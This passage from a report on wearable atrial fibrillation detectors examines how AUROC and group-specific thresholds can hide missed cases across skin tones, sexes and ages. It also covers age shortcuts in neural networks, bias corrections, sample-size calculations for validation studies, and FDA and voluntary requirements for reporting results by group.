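| Scores of other recordings | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% |

In each group, the AF recording has the higher score in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so both AUROCs are 0.96. But the device misses one AF recording in group A and three in group B. If group B had its own threshold of 0.40, its sensitivity would be 80 percent, the same as group A's. Sensitivities reported with a separate threshold for each group would therefore, like the AUROCs, not show that the device misses more AF recordings in group B.

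The benchmark used separate thresholds. This is not stated directly in the article, but it follows from the results for flutter. In the 13-rhythm task, the specificity for flutter was 75 percent in women, 62 percent in men and 60 percent in all patients together. With one shared threshold, the overall specificity would be a weighted average of the figures for women and men, so it would lie between 62 and 75 percent.

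The sensitivities of 92 percent in women and 93 percent in men therefore assume a threshold adjusted for each sex, so they do not show how many cases the network would miss in women or men with a single threshold. The same applies to the results by ethnicity and weight.

#### The other rhythms in the comparison

An AUROC also depends on which other rhythms a group's recordings contain. In one task, the network separated normal heart rhythms of any speed from everything else. Its AUROC was 0.93 in both white and Black patients but 0.82 in Hispanic patients. At 80 percent specificity, it recognized 93 percent of normal recordings from white patients and 66 percent of those from Hispanic patients.

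The AUROC for detecting AF and flutter together was 0.95 in both white and Hispanic patients, so the large apparent ethnic gap probably came from other rhythms, such as the steady beat produced by some pacemakers, which looks much like a normal rhythm in an optical signal. The test data would have included only about 50 Hispanic patients, so a few with pacemakers could have lowered the group's result.

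Pooling recordings can also make a detector look better than it is in any single group. The network's overall AUROC for normal rhythm at a normal rate was 0.93, but it was 0.72 among recordings with a slow heart rate, 0.86 among those with a medium rate and 0.76 among those with a fast rate. In the pooled data, heart rate alone helps to separate this rhythm from slower and faster ones, but it helps much less within each range of heart rates.

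Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups seem to reflect differences in the pulse wave rather than systematic bias in the model, but they did not test this explanation. Even if it is correct, the network could still miss AF in patients with unusual pulse waves.

The benchmark does not report AF results by age, although the dataset includes each patient's age and the researchers balanced the ages when they divided the data. Differences in age could therefore contribute to the results by weight, or hide a difference between women and men. Other researchers could use the available data and code to apply one threshold to everyone and count the missed AF in women and men of the same age.

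## What models learn from unbalanced training data, and what corrects it

Training data can make a detector less accurate for some wearers even when their optical signal is good. If a group is rare in the data, its errors barely change the average error that training reduces. If the people with AF in the data are much older than those without it, a neural network can score well partly by recognizing signs of age in the pulse wave. Corrections exist for both problems, but there is little evidence on how well they work in AF detectors.

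### When a group is rare

A network learns by reducing its average loss, which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. For one recording, the usual loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. A q of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a q of 0.5, equivalent to a coin toss, gives 0.693.

Suppose 95 percent of the training recordings come from people with light skin and 5 percent from people with dark skin:

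average loss = 0.95 × (loss on light skin) + 0.05 × (loss on dark skin)

The first network in the table performs well on light skin but no better than chance on dark skin. For simplicity, q is the same for every recording in a group.

| | q on light skin | q on dark skin | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.135 |
| Gap on dark skin removed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Light skin slightly improved | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.104 |

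Raising q on light skin from 0.90 to 0.93 lowers the average loss as much as removing the whole gap on dark skin. A network with enough capacity and data can make both improvements, but if one limits the other, training to minimize average loss does not prioritize the rare group.

Proportions in real training sets can be close to these. For *Learning From Alarms* (2022), Ding, Guo and colleagues built a training set of 8.5 million optical recordings from intensive-care patients in San Francisco, using bedside monitor alarms as labels. Black patients made up 7.5 percent of the AF group.

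The same arithmetic applies when researchers choose between finished models. *PaPaGei* (2024) describes an open network trained on 20 million finger recordings. In a test of blood pressure estimation on 231 people, it had the lowest error overall and on light skin, but two other models did better on dark skin. Researchers who chose by overall error would have passed over the models that worked best for people with dark skin.

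However, a model is not always less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data. Noseworthy, Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested a network that detects a weakly pumping heart from an ECG in *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Its AUROC was 0.931 in 44,524 non-Hispanic white patients and 0.937 in 651 Black patients. A version trained only on non-Hispanic white patients still reached at least 0.930 in every racial and ethnic group. But an ECG does not depend on light passing through the skin, so this is weak evidence about optical sensors, and groups with equal AUROCs can still have different sensitivities.

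### When age gives away the answer

The second problem arises from how researchers collect recordings. People in AF are easiest to find in hospital wards or clinics that treat it, and the comparison group often comes from somewhere else.

DeepBeat, a large public dataset of wrist recordings, is an example of unbalanced training data. For *Multi-task deep learning for cardiac rhythm detection in wearable devices*, Torres-Soto and Ashley (2020) recorded 107 people about to have a procedure to restore a normal rhythm. Their average age was 68, and 79 percent were men. Most of the comparison recordings came from 41 people taking an exercise stress test. Their average age was 56, and about 65 percent were men. A network trained on these recordings could therefore separate the groups partly by age, sex or the effects of exercise. The *Good Practice Guide* adds that the AF labels reflect each patient's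 history, not the rhythm in each window. The project behind the guide rearranged the dataset to have equal numbers of AF and non-AF cases, but this does not by itself remove the age difference between the groups.

The San Francisco data show how well age alone can predict whether a patient is in the AF group. The table divides the patients Ding and colleagues describe into the AF group and everyone else.

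| Age | AF group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 4,251 (74%) | 7,906 (35%) |
| 55 to 64 | 928 (16%) | 4,442 (20%) |
| 40 to 54 | 419 (7%) | 3,953 (17%) |
| 22 to 39 | 147 (3%) | 2,568 (11%) |
| Under 22 | 34 (1%) | 3,891 (17%) |

A rule that classified every patient aged 65 or over as having AF, regardless of their pulse, would have a sensitivity of 74 percent and a specificity of 65 percent. Ranking patients by these five age bands gives an AUROC of 0.73, or 0.68 excluding patients under 22. Testing at another hospital would not reveal that a model had learned such a rule, because AF patients are older there too.

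Not every study has this weakness. In the tables of Ding's review, the average ages in a study by Kabutoya and colleagues were 66.5 with AF and 67.7 without. In a study by Väliaho and colleagues, they were 77 with AF and 67 without, but the detector used only the intervals between pulses, which contain much less information about age than the shape of the pulse wave does.

### What a network can read from the pulse

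A network can use age as a shortcut only if it can infer age from the signal. Several recent systems can, and most are foundation models, which researchers train on huge numbers of unlabeled recordings to learn general features and then reuse for other tasks.

*Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023) describes a foundation model trained at Apple on recordings from about 141,000 watch owners. A simple regression on the model's features estimated age with an average error of 3.2 years and separated men from women with an AUROC of 0.993. PaPaGei's features gave an average age error of 7.8 years and identified sex correctly 79 percent of the time.

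Others have since tested the idea on different sensors. *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* used an Oura ring on 160 healthy adults. In *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*, Brag (2026) compared three open models on finger recordings from surgical patients, and Pulse-PPG did best. In *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained their own networks on the UK Biobank, a large British health database.

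| Source | Recordings | Average error in age (years) | Error from guessing the average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaspourazad and colleagues | Apple Watch, about 140 one-minute recordings per person | 3.2 | Not given |
| Karpurapu and colleagues | One finger pulse from each of 170,624 people aged about 40 to 70 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| *Vascular age estimation* | Oura ring overnight, 160 people | 7.3 | Not given |
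| Brag | Ten-second finger recordings, 906 people aged 18 to 92 | 9.3 | 11.9 |

Karpurapu and colleagues doubt Apple's figure. They found very similar pulse waves in people decades apart in age, and their best network did only modestly better than guessing. Apple has released neither the data nor the model, so outsiders cannot check the result. But Apple averaged many recordings per person from adults of all ages, while the Biobank data that Karpurapu and colleagues used had one pulse per person and a narrow range of ages. The dispute also matters little for the shortcut, because even their network reduced the error by a quarter.

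The shape of the wave carries most of this information in a short recording. Brag found that seven measures of heart rate and its variability, taken over ten seconds, lowered the error only from 11.9 to 11.5 years. Pulse-PPG had an error of 9.3 years on the same recordings. Apple got the error down to 6.1 years using only heart rate and its variability over 30 days, so timing is more informative about age when a device combines many readings.

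Body weight also affects the shape of the signal. In *WavesFM*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's foundation model on data from 11,736 participants in a Fitbit study. The model identified obesity with an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.817 for a version that had only heart rate, heart rate variability and movement data. Skin tone can also be inferred to some extent, as the blood pressure recordings in the previous section showed.

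Training makes these models' features reflect such traits more strongly. Apple's training made the features of two recordings from the same person more similar and those of different people less similar, which favors traits that stay constant in a person. When the researchers instead paired altered copies of a single recording, the error in estimating age doubled to 6.6 years. A classifier built on features from the same-person pairing could easily use age, whatever its task. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one set of features to detect AF and to infer age and sex.

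### Testing for the shortcut

Comparing people with AF to age-matched controls is the most direct test of whether a detector relies on age. For each person with AF, researchers choose someone without AF of about the same age, then measure the detector's performance again. The AUROC of a detector that relied on age alone would fall to 0.5.

Researchers can also calculate the AUROC separately within narrow age bands. In the San Francisco table, ranking patients by age band alone gives an AUROC of 0.73 over all patients but 0.5 within each band, because everyone in a band has the same score. This method requires enough AF patients in every band, but only 181 of the 5,779 patients in the AF group were under 40.

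Performance may drop after matching even if the network did not use age, because older controls have more premature beats, which make them harder to classify for any detector that relies on rhythm. Comparing recordings from the same person in and out of AF avoids most of this problem, since age, sex and skin tone stay the same. The TriggersAF dataset would allow this comparison. According to the *Good Practice Guide*, it contains about a week of simultaneous ECG and wrist recordings from each of 133 patients in Vilnius, 45 of whom had a total of 307 AF episodes during that week.

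AF detectors may use age as a shortcut, since networks can estimate age and AF patients are usually older. However, no published experiment seems to have shown a detector using age to predict AF.

Some results count against the extreme possibility that a network mainly recognizes older people, or people who are not exercising, instead of AF. Torres-Soto and Ashley also tested DeepBeat's network on 15 people who wore a different device in daily life and whose average age was 67. Eleven of them had no AF. A network that relied mainly on age or inactivity would have raised many false alarms in these eleven, but DeepBeat's wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of their windows. It also caught 925 of the 929 windows with AF. The test was small and used only recordings of excellent quality. The Study Watch likewise had a specificity of 98.1 percent among people who all had a history of AF.

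A weaker effect could go undetected in both tests. A network might detect most AF by its rhythm but rely on the shape of the wave in doubtful cases. It would then miss more AF in young people and raise more false alarms in older people. Few validation studies include enough young people with AF to reveal this pattern.

### More data from the rare group

The most obvious correction is to collect more recordings from people for whom a model works poorly. In *Does Skin Tone Affect Machine Learning Classification Accuracy Applied to Photoplethysmography Signals?*, Aston trained a model to recognize high blood pressure using only people with Fitzpatrick type I skin. Its accuracy was significantly lower on every other type except type V. In a later version of the experiment, accuracy fell for type V as well. Training on all skin types then improved results for the darker types, except type V.

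This is limited support for adding more varied data. The second model also had more recordings to learn from, so some of the improvement may have come from quantity rather than variety. Accuracy also depends on how common high blood pressure was in each group. The sensor sat on the inner arm, where skin is usually lighter than under a watch, so skin tone could have a larger effect in practice.

The source of the training data can matter more than the amount. The AI-PPG Age model was trained on data from 212,231 Biobank participants. When Brag applied it unchanged to the surgical patients, who were 18 to 92 years old, it estimated that all of them were between 38 and 67. Its average error was 11.5 years, barely better than guessing. Fitting a simple regression to its features, using about 700 of the new patients at a time, reduced the error to 9.7 years.

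Artificial recordings cost less than real ones, but they can only recombine features already in the real ones. Ding and colleagues report that recordings generated by a network improved their AF detection at first, but the gains leveled off once there were 2 million generated recordings. They then began collecting real ones.

### Reweighting and the worst group's loss

If developers cannot get more data, they can give each recording from the rare group more weight during training. A group with 5 percent of the recordings counts as much as one with 95 percent if each of its recordings gets 19 times the weight.

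A more radical method ignores the average and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the set of the network's adjustable values and L_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, training keeps shifting weight toward the group with the highest loss. The next table compares the starting network from the earlier example with one that is much better on dark skin but slightly worse on light skin.

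| | q on light skin | q on dark skin | Ordinary average loss | Loss with equal group weights | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.135 | 0.399 | 0.693 |
| Trade-off | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.136 | 0.208 | 0.288 |

Ordinary training would not lead to this trade-off, because the average loss rises slightly. Either correction would lead to it, and the model would then perform worse for people with light skin.

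Neither correction adds information. If the rare group consists of a few people with thousands of recordings each, a large network can memorize them. Its loss on the group then falls to almost nothing in training, but it performs as badly as before on new members of the group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-group training failed for this reason unless they kept the network from fitting its training data too closely.

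If melanin weakens the signal so much that some recordings from dark skin are unreadable, the network's loss on those recordings will stay high however it is trained. Worst-group training would then keep reducing accuracy for everyone else without being able to close the gap.

Attempts to correct unequal performance in other kinds of medical data have had discouraging results. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods of training these classifiers. Those aimed at the group with the worst performance did no better than balancing the data, and those that equalized performance did so by making it worse for every group. Chest X-rays differ greatly from pulse waves, so the methods might work better on AF detectors, but this needs testing.

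### Separate thresholds

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers models for skin photographs and eye scans, attributes such gaps to using one decision threshold for everyone. As in the previous section's example, lowering the threshold for a group with lower scores can recover missed cases. This is much easier than changing the network because it requires no retraining.

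The change causes more false alarms in the group it is meant to help. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 recordings from one group, of which 200 show AF.

| | Shared threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 92% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| AF recordings detected | 160 | 184 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 |
| PPV | 77% | 56% |

Each additional AF recording detected brings about four false alarms. If AF were half as common in the group, it would bring about eight.

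Setting the threshold also requires data from people in the group who have AF. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 such people, even if their results are independent. The FibriCheck study included about five people with both AF and dark skin. A threshold tuned to so few people could easily perform worse than the shared one for others in the group.

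### Removing the trait from the network

The age shortcut calls for a different remedy, since the aim is to stop the network from using a trait. In adversarial training, a second network (the adversary) tries to predict the wearer's age from the detector's internal features. Training adjusts the detector to reduce this quantity:

(loss in detecting AF) − λ × (adversary's loss in predicting age)

The minus sign means that the detector's training loss falls when the adversary predicts age poorly. The weight λ sets how much accuracy in detecting AF the designers will give up to hide age.

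Removing all information about age would make the detector less accurate, because AF is more common in older people. Even a perfect detector that used only rhythm would therefore help the adversary predict age. Designers can avoid this by having the adversary predict age separately among recordings with AF and recordings without it, so that the presence of AF no longer helps.

A cruder way to hide age is to discard the shape of the wave and keep only the intervals between heartbeats. This may make detection only slightly worse. In the small comparison by Aschbacher and colleagues described at the start, a network given only sequences of heartbeats did almost as well as one given the raw waveform.

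Neither method suits skin tone. If melanin has weakened the signal, a network that cannot tell has no way to allow for it.

### Should the model know the wearer's race?

Designers could instead give the model the wearer's race as an input. If AF really is about half as common in Black Americans, as the implanted monitors suggested, a model that doesn't use race will overestimate the chance of AF in Black wearers, and more of their alerts will be false.

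Beza Merid and Vanessa Volpe argue against such adjustments in *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies*. Doctors have long used "race corrections" to adjust the results of lung and kidney function tests according to a patient's self-reported race. Merid and Volpe object that these corrections treat a social category as a biological one. The corrections can also make Black patients appear healthier than they are, so that they have to be sicker than white patients to qualify for the same care.

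Suppose a model estimates a 60 percent probability of AF from the pulse alone and alerts the wearer above 50 percent. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the training records show AF half as often in Black patients as in white patients, a model that also uses race as an input will roughly halve the odds for a Black wearer to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent. The model will then alert a white wearer but not a Black wearer with the same pulse. If AF is rarer in Black patients' records only because doctors missed it, the watch will also miss cases in Black wearers.

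Merid and Volpe also extend the term "race correction" to sensors that work poorly on dark skin. They consider this a hidden form of correction because doctors then have to adjust for the poor performance when they interpret the results. Most devices measure resting heart rate about equally well on light and dark skin, so Merid and Volpe overstate the evidence when they write that green light cannot accurately detect signals such as heart rate in people without lighter skin. But their objection to using race as an input does not depend on that claim.

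Race is also a poor basis for correcting the effect of skin tone on the optical signal. A weaker signal in dark skin would call for a lower detection threshold, while a lower base rate of atrial fibrillation would call for a higher one. A single adjustment for race would combine the two and treat light-skinned and dark-skinned Black wearers alike. Using measured skin tone avoids this because it concerns only the path of the light.

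Signal quality is even more direct, since it also reflects a loose band, cold hands or a tattoo, and the watch can measure it without input from the wearer. When Torres-Soto and Ashley trained their network, DeepBeat, to assess signal quality as well as rhythm, its sensitivity rose from 49 to 97 percent, while specificity stayed at about 90 percent. But they attribute part of the gain to removing poor recordings, which could mean less monitoring for people with dark skin, and they did not report results by skin tone.

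A quality score also has to identify the recordings in which AF is likely to be missed. FibriCheck's software missed AF in the ten recordings from dark skin even though they had passed its quality check, so a correction based on that check alone would not have prevented those misses.

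## Who is included in validation studies and what regulators ask for

Few studies of AF detection report results by skin tone or race, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not specifically require companies to publish these breakdowns for AF alerts. Most studies include too few people with dark skin to measure sensitivity reliably in that group. Hundreds of participants could be enough if a study sought out people with both dark skin and AF, whereas a study without recruitment targets would need thousands.

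### Two studies out of 130

In their review, Li and colleagues screened 4,981 articles on PPG and cardiovascular disease and included 635, of which 130 were clinical studies of AF detection. Among those 130, only the Fitbit and Study Watch trials reported results by race, and the review highlighted the racial gaps in those trials. None reported results by skin tone.

Of the 130 studies, 11 discussed technical limitations related to skin pigment, and 11 discussed the underrepresentation of people with darker skin. None discussed the weaknesses of the Fitzpatrick scale or other ways of recording skin tone.

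The review covered articles published up to May 1, 2024. The FibriCheck study by Sollee and colleagues, published in November 2025, brings the count to three and is the only one with results by skin tone. The intensive-care benchmark of March 2026 would be a fourth if a reanalysis of bedside recordings counts as a clinical study. But researchers have published other new studies without such results, so the proportion may not have risen.

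### Who takes part in studies of wearables

A second review, *The Representation of Different Populations* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, August 2026), covers the other measurements that consumer wearables make with light, mainly heart rate. It includes 186 studies with 8,786 participants, but half the studies had 30 participants or fewer. Only 35 studies (19 percent) reported Fitzpatrick skin types. Reporting has become more common, rising from 1 of 24 studies in 2019 to 5 of 13 in the first half of 2025.

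| Group | Median share of a study's participants | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 0% | 20% |
| Obesity (BMI 30 or more) | 0% | 14% |
| Underweight (BMI under 18.5) | 3% | 7% |
| Fitzpatrick type V | 0% | Not reported |
| Fitzpatrick type VI | 0% | Not reported |

The figures for skin types V and VI come from only 19 studies with 876 participants, because the other studies did not report skin type in enough detail. The share of participants with these skin types could be even lower in studies that did not record skin type. The 186 studies took place in 32 countries. No study was in Africa, and only one was in India.

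The two columns differ for older people because 97 percent of the older participants were in the 49 studies of patients, which averaged about 100 participants each. The other 137 studies averaged about 28 participants and included almost no one over 65. Many heart-rate studies involve hard exercise, which can be unsafe for older people, and 31 studies accepted only younger adults.

All these shares are estimates, because Schipper and colleagues usually had only the average and standard deviation of ages in each study and assumed that ages followed a bell curve. For a study of 30 adults with an average age of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, this method puts about 2 percent of participants over 65, or 0.6 of a person, which the researchers rounded down to zero. Some studies in the zero category may therefore have included someone over 65.

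AF studies probably do not have the same shortage of older people, because they often recruit heart patients. In the pooled analysis by Barrera and colleagues, for example, the median age was 66.5. There is no similar reason to expect AF studies to include more people with dark skin.

Whether a group is underrepresented also depends on the standard of comparison. Schipper and colleagues compared each group with an equal share, or 25 percent for each of four weight categories. A sample with 3 percent underweight people has too few by that standard, but enough to match the general population, where only 1.6 percent are underweight. The researchers recommend equal shares for studies that compare groups, and population shares for studies that estimate how well a device works overall.

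Neither standard ensures that a study of AF detection has enough people with AF in each group. The FibriCheck study met its target for participants with darker skin, but only about five of its patients had both AF and skin type V or VI.

### How many people a group needs

Only people with AF provide information about sensitivity. The number needed to estimate it with a given precision is approximately:

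n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

To estimate sensitivity with a 95% confidence interval, a study needs about 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d² people with AF, where s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. For an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05², or 73 people.

If the group makes up 10 percent of recruits and a quarter of recruits have AF, 2.5 percent of recruits belong to the group and have AF. Finding 73 of them requires 73/0.025, or 2,920 recruits.

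A study may instead aim to show that sensitivity differs between two groups. The number of people with AF needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. For sensitivities of 96 and 80 percent, close to the overall and dark-skin figures for FibriCheck, the formula gives 61 people with AF in each group.

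| Aim | People with AF needed in the group | Total recruits, if 2.5% belong to the group and have AF |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 points | 73 | 2,920 |
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points | 246 | 9,840 |
| Distinguish 96% from 80% | 61 | 2,440 |
| Distinguish 96% from 90% | 280 | 11,200 |
| Distinguish 96% from 93% | 902 | 36,080 |

The first two rows show that a study designed for a sensitivity of 95 percent gives a less precise estimate if the device works worse than expected. With 73 people with AF and a true sensitivity of 80 percent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points instead of 5. The formula is only approximate at high sensitivities. If a device detected AF in 69 of the 73 people, a more exact method would give a confidence interval of about 87 to 98 percent.

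The number for comparing groups is slightly too high when one group is much larger than the other. If nine-tenths of the people with AF in a study belong to the larger group, about 51 people with AF in the smaller group would be enough to distinguish 96 from 80 percent, which reduces the total to 2,040 recruits.

Detecting smaller gaps requires far larger studies, although these gaps can still matter to patients. A device with 90 percent sensitivity misses 10 percent of cases, two and a half times as many as a device with 96 percent sensitivity.

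Estimating sensitivity for combinations of traits requires more recruits. A separate estimate for women in the smaller group would require about 5,840 recruits if half the group were women. In a screening trial where 1.4 percent of participants had atrial fibrillation, even an estimate for the whole smaller group would require about 52,000 recruits, all wearing a reference ECG.

These calculations are based on the number of people, and extra recordings from the same person add less information than recordings from new people. If the within-person correlation were 0.5, ten recordings from each of 40 people would provide about as much information as one recording from each of 73 people.

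### Seeking out the missing people

Targeted recruitment requires far fewer participants. Suppose researchers divide participants by skin type into three groups (I and II, III and IV, V and VI) and recruit until each group has 73 people with AF. They need 219 people with AF in total, whereas the untargeted study of 2,920 people would include 730 with AF, only 73 of them in the smaller group.

The study also needs people without AF to measure false alarms. If it included 73 in each group and the device gave no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate in a group could still be as high as 5 percent. At that rate, if the device had a sensitivity of 95 percent and 5 percent of the people tested had AF, half of all alerts would be false. With 400 people without AF in each group and no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.9 percent. The whole study would then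 need 1,419 participants, about half as many as the untargeted one.

The choice of hospitals can greatly affect how many patients with dark skin a study includes. In the FibriCheck study, 20 percent of the American patients had skin type V or VI, compared with 1 of the 78 others. Even so, if patients with both dark skin and AF were as common as in the whole study, finding 73 of them would take about 3,400 participants.

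People with intermittent AF are harder to study because they may have no episode while wearing the device. In the Study Watch trial, about 30 percent had an episode within two weeks. At that rate, a similar trial would need to enroll about 240 people with diagnosed AF from a demographic group to observe AF in 73 of them.

People recruited because they already have an AF diagnosis may have longer, more easily detected episodes than people with undiagnosed AF. If doctors miss more AF in Black patients, the Black patients who are diagnosed may have unusually obvious AF. Participants without AF should come from the same clinics and be of similar ages, to avoid the age shortcut described in the previous section. Researchers choose how many participants in these studies have AF, so they have to calculate PPV from a realistic base rate.

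A targeted study can therefore show whether a device recognizes AF equally well in different groups, but finding out how many people in each group would benefit from alerts requires a screening trial like Fitbit's or Apple's.

### What the FDA requires of AF alerts

When the FDA authorized Apple's alerts on September 11, 2018, it created a category for software that analyzes consumers' PPG data for irregular rhythms. Apple used the De Novo process, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. Companies with similar products can now apply through a simpler process, 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to an authorized one.

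Products in this category have to meet five requirements, known as special controls, which appear in the Federal Register's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022):

1. Clinical tests have to show how the algorithm performs "under anticipated conditions of use".
2. The company has to test and document the software, including the detection algorithm.
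3. Laboratory tests have to show that the device can recognize an adequate optical signal.
4. Usability tests have to show that people can use the device correctly, understand its output and know when to seek medical care.
5. The labeling has to summarize the clinical tests and describe situations in which the device may perform worse than expected.

None of the FDA's special controls mentions age, sex, skin tone, race or ethnicity. The FDA could interpret "anticipated conditions of use" to include use by people with dark skin, and it lists missed rhythms due to a poor optical signal as a risk. But the controls do not set a minimum number of participants from any group or require companies to publish results by group.

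Innolitics' *Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software For Over-The-Counter Use* lists five authorizations in the category, four for Apple (2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023) and one for Fitbit (2022). It does not list the Study Watch or FibriCheck.

Even researchers comparing authorized devices often have only overall accuracy figures. Sollee and colleagues compared FibriCheck with seven earlier FDA clearances, including one for FibriCheck's previous version. Sensitivities for the seven ranged from 85 to 99 percent. The comparison gives only one sensitivity and one specificity for each device, so it cannot show which works best on dark skin.

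The FDA's records of problems after release are unlikely to reveal such gaps either, because people usually don't know when a watch has missed their AF and so don't report it. The agency's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this category lists a single adverse event report, from 2025.

### What Apple tested and what the FDA published

The FDA's summary of the 2018 decision, reposted in Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, reports "no clinically relevant difference" between the lightest and darkest skin types in the test of 1,124 people described at the start. It concludes that the algorithm needs no adjustment for skin tone, but gives no sensitivity or specificity for any skin type.

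Apple reports that its development studies included 2,300 people without AF and more than 500 with it. If the skin tone test had the same mix, about ten of the roughly 55 people with type VI skin had AF, though the actual number may have been higher. Even if the algorithm recognized AF in all ten, its true sensitivity in that group could be as low as 69 percent.

The clinical evidence came from the Apple Heart Study's early subset of 269 people, 80 percent of whom were men. In that subset, 57 people had another alert while wearing an ECG patch. If women made up the same share of those 57, about 11 were women.

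The study found a positive predictive value of 66.6 percent for single irregular tachograms, which fell short of its main target. The FDA removed the target from the public document. The FDA accepted the secondary results as support for the device.

Apple's labeling warns that movement, dark tattoos and poor blood flow can affect the alerts, but the limitations in the summary do not include dark skin, which is consistent with Apple's finding of no relevant difference. However, the algorithms have changed since 2018, and a skin tone test of one version is weak evidence about another. In a later validation study that Innolitics summarizes, Apple's newer AFib History algorithm had a sensitivity of 92.6 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for a version of the alert algorithm, and a slightly lower specificity (98.8 percent compared with 99.6 percent).

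AFib History estimates how much of each week people with diagnosed AF spend in AF. The FDA has accepted the feature as a tool for trials of ablation, a procedure that destroys heart tissue to treat AF. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes a validation study of 280 people in which the weekly estimates differed from those of an ECG patch by an average of 0.67 percentage points.

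Apple analyzed the results by sex, race, ethnicity, age and Fitzpatrick skin type. The FDA says accuracy was similar across these groups but did not publish the figures, and it notes that the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. It did publish detailed results for the 36 people who had already had an ablation, including an upper limit on the error that slightly exceeded the 15 percent target. It could have published equally detailed results by skin tone, with the same warning about small numbers.

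Similar average accuracy across groups is also limited evidence that the feature detects AF equally well in each. Of 279 weekly comparisons, 175 came from people who had no AF that week, and a feature that always reported zero would have been exactly right for all of them. Only 104 people had any AF, so a group that made up a tenth of the participants would have included about ten people with AF.

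### Draft guidance on pulse oximeters

The FDA has proposed more specific recommendations for testing and labeling pulse oximeters in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), prompted partly by concern that skin pigment affects accuracy. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft followed several advisory committee meetings and a 2023 discussion paper.

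The draft recommends more participants in clinical tests than earlier guidance did. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA also plans to publish a list of oximeters that work equally well across skin tones. To encourage companies to test devices already on sale, the FDA generally intends to review updated labeling within 30 days if new clinical data show comparable performance without changes to the device.

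The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finalizing it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began that month, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. Final guidance on AI-enabled devices, which could be relevant to neural networks that detect AF, is a top priority.

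The final oximeter guidance would not be binding, and earlier recommendations had a limited effect. In 2013, the FDA recommended testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a team led by Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's public summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. At least one term appeared in 4.1 percent of summaries from before that recommendation and 25 percent of those since 2016. These figures measure disclosure better than testing, because some companies may have tested different skin tones without reporting it in the summary.

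Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues consider the new draft a great step forward but warn that it could cause unintended harm unless the FDA refines it.

The draft applies to oximeters for medical purposes. It does not cover AF detection or oximeters sold for general wellness, which include many of the devices sold in pharmacies and online. Its recommended participant numbers also would not transfer directly to AF studies. Researchers can test an oximeter by having healthy volunteers breathe air with less oxygen, so every volunteer can provide low readings. Researchers would not induce AF in healthy volunteers to test a watch, so they have to find people in each group who already have it.

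But the FDA could apply the same principles to AF alerts by asking companies to test enough people with dark skin and to publish the results. The requirement would have to specify the number of people with AF in each group as well as the number of participants.

### Voluntary standards

Two sets of voluntary standards address who takes part in studies of wearables, one from the research network INTERLIVE and the other from the American National Standards Institute and the Consumer Technology Association (ANSI/CTA). According to Schipper and colleagues, both recommend that heart rate studies report participants' sex, age, height, weight, BMI and skin tone (on the Fitzpatrick scale).

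Schipper and colleagues want to extend these recommendations to other optical measurements and want journals to endorse them. They also suggest that funders and peer reviewers check whether a study has recruited suitable participants.

Reporting participants' traits would show who is missing from a study, but not whether the device works equally well for those included. The FibriCheck study reported the number of patients with each skin type and the sensitivity in each of three skin tone groups, but readers have to work out how many patients with dark skin had AF. Standards for AF studies could recommend that researchers state, for each group, how many people had AF, how many the device missed and how many recordings it rejected.
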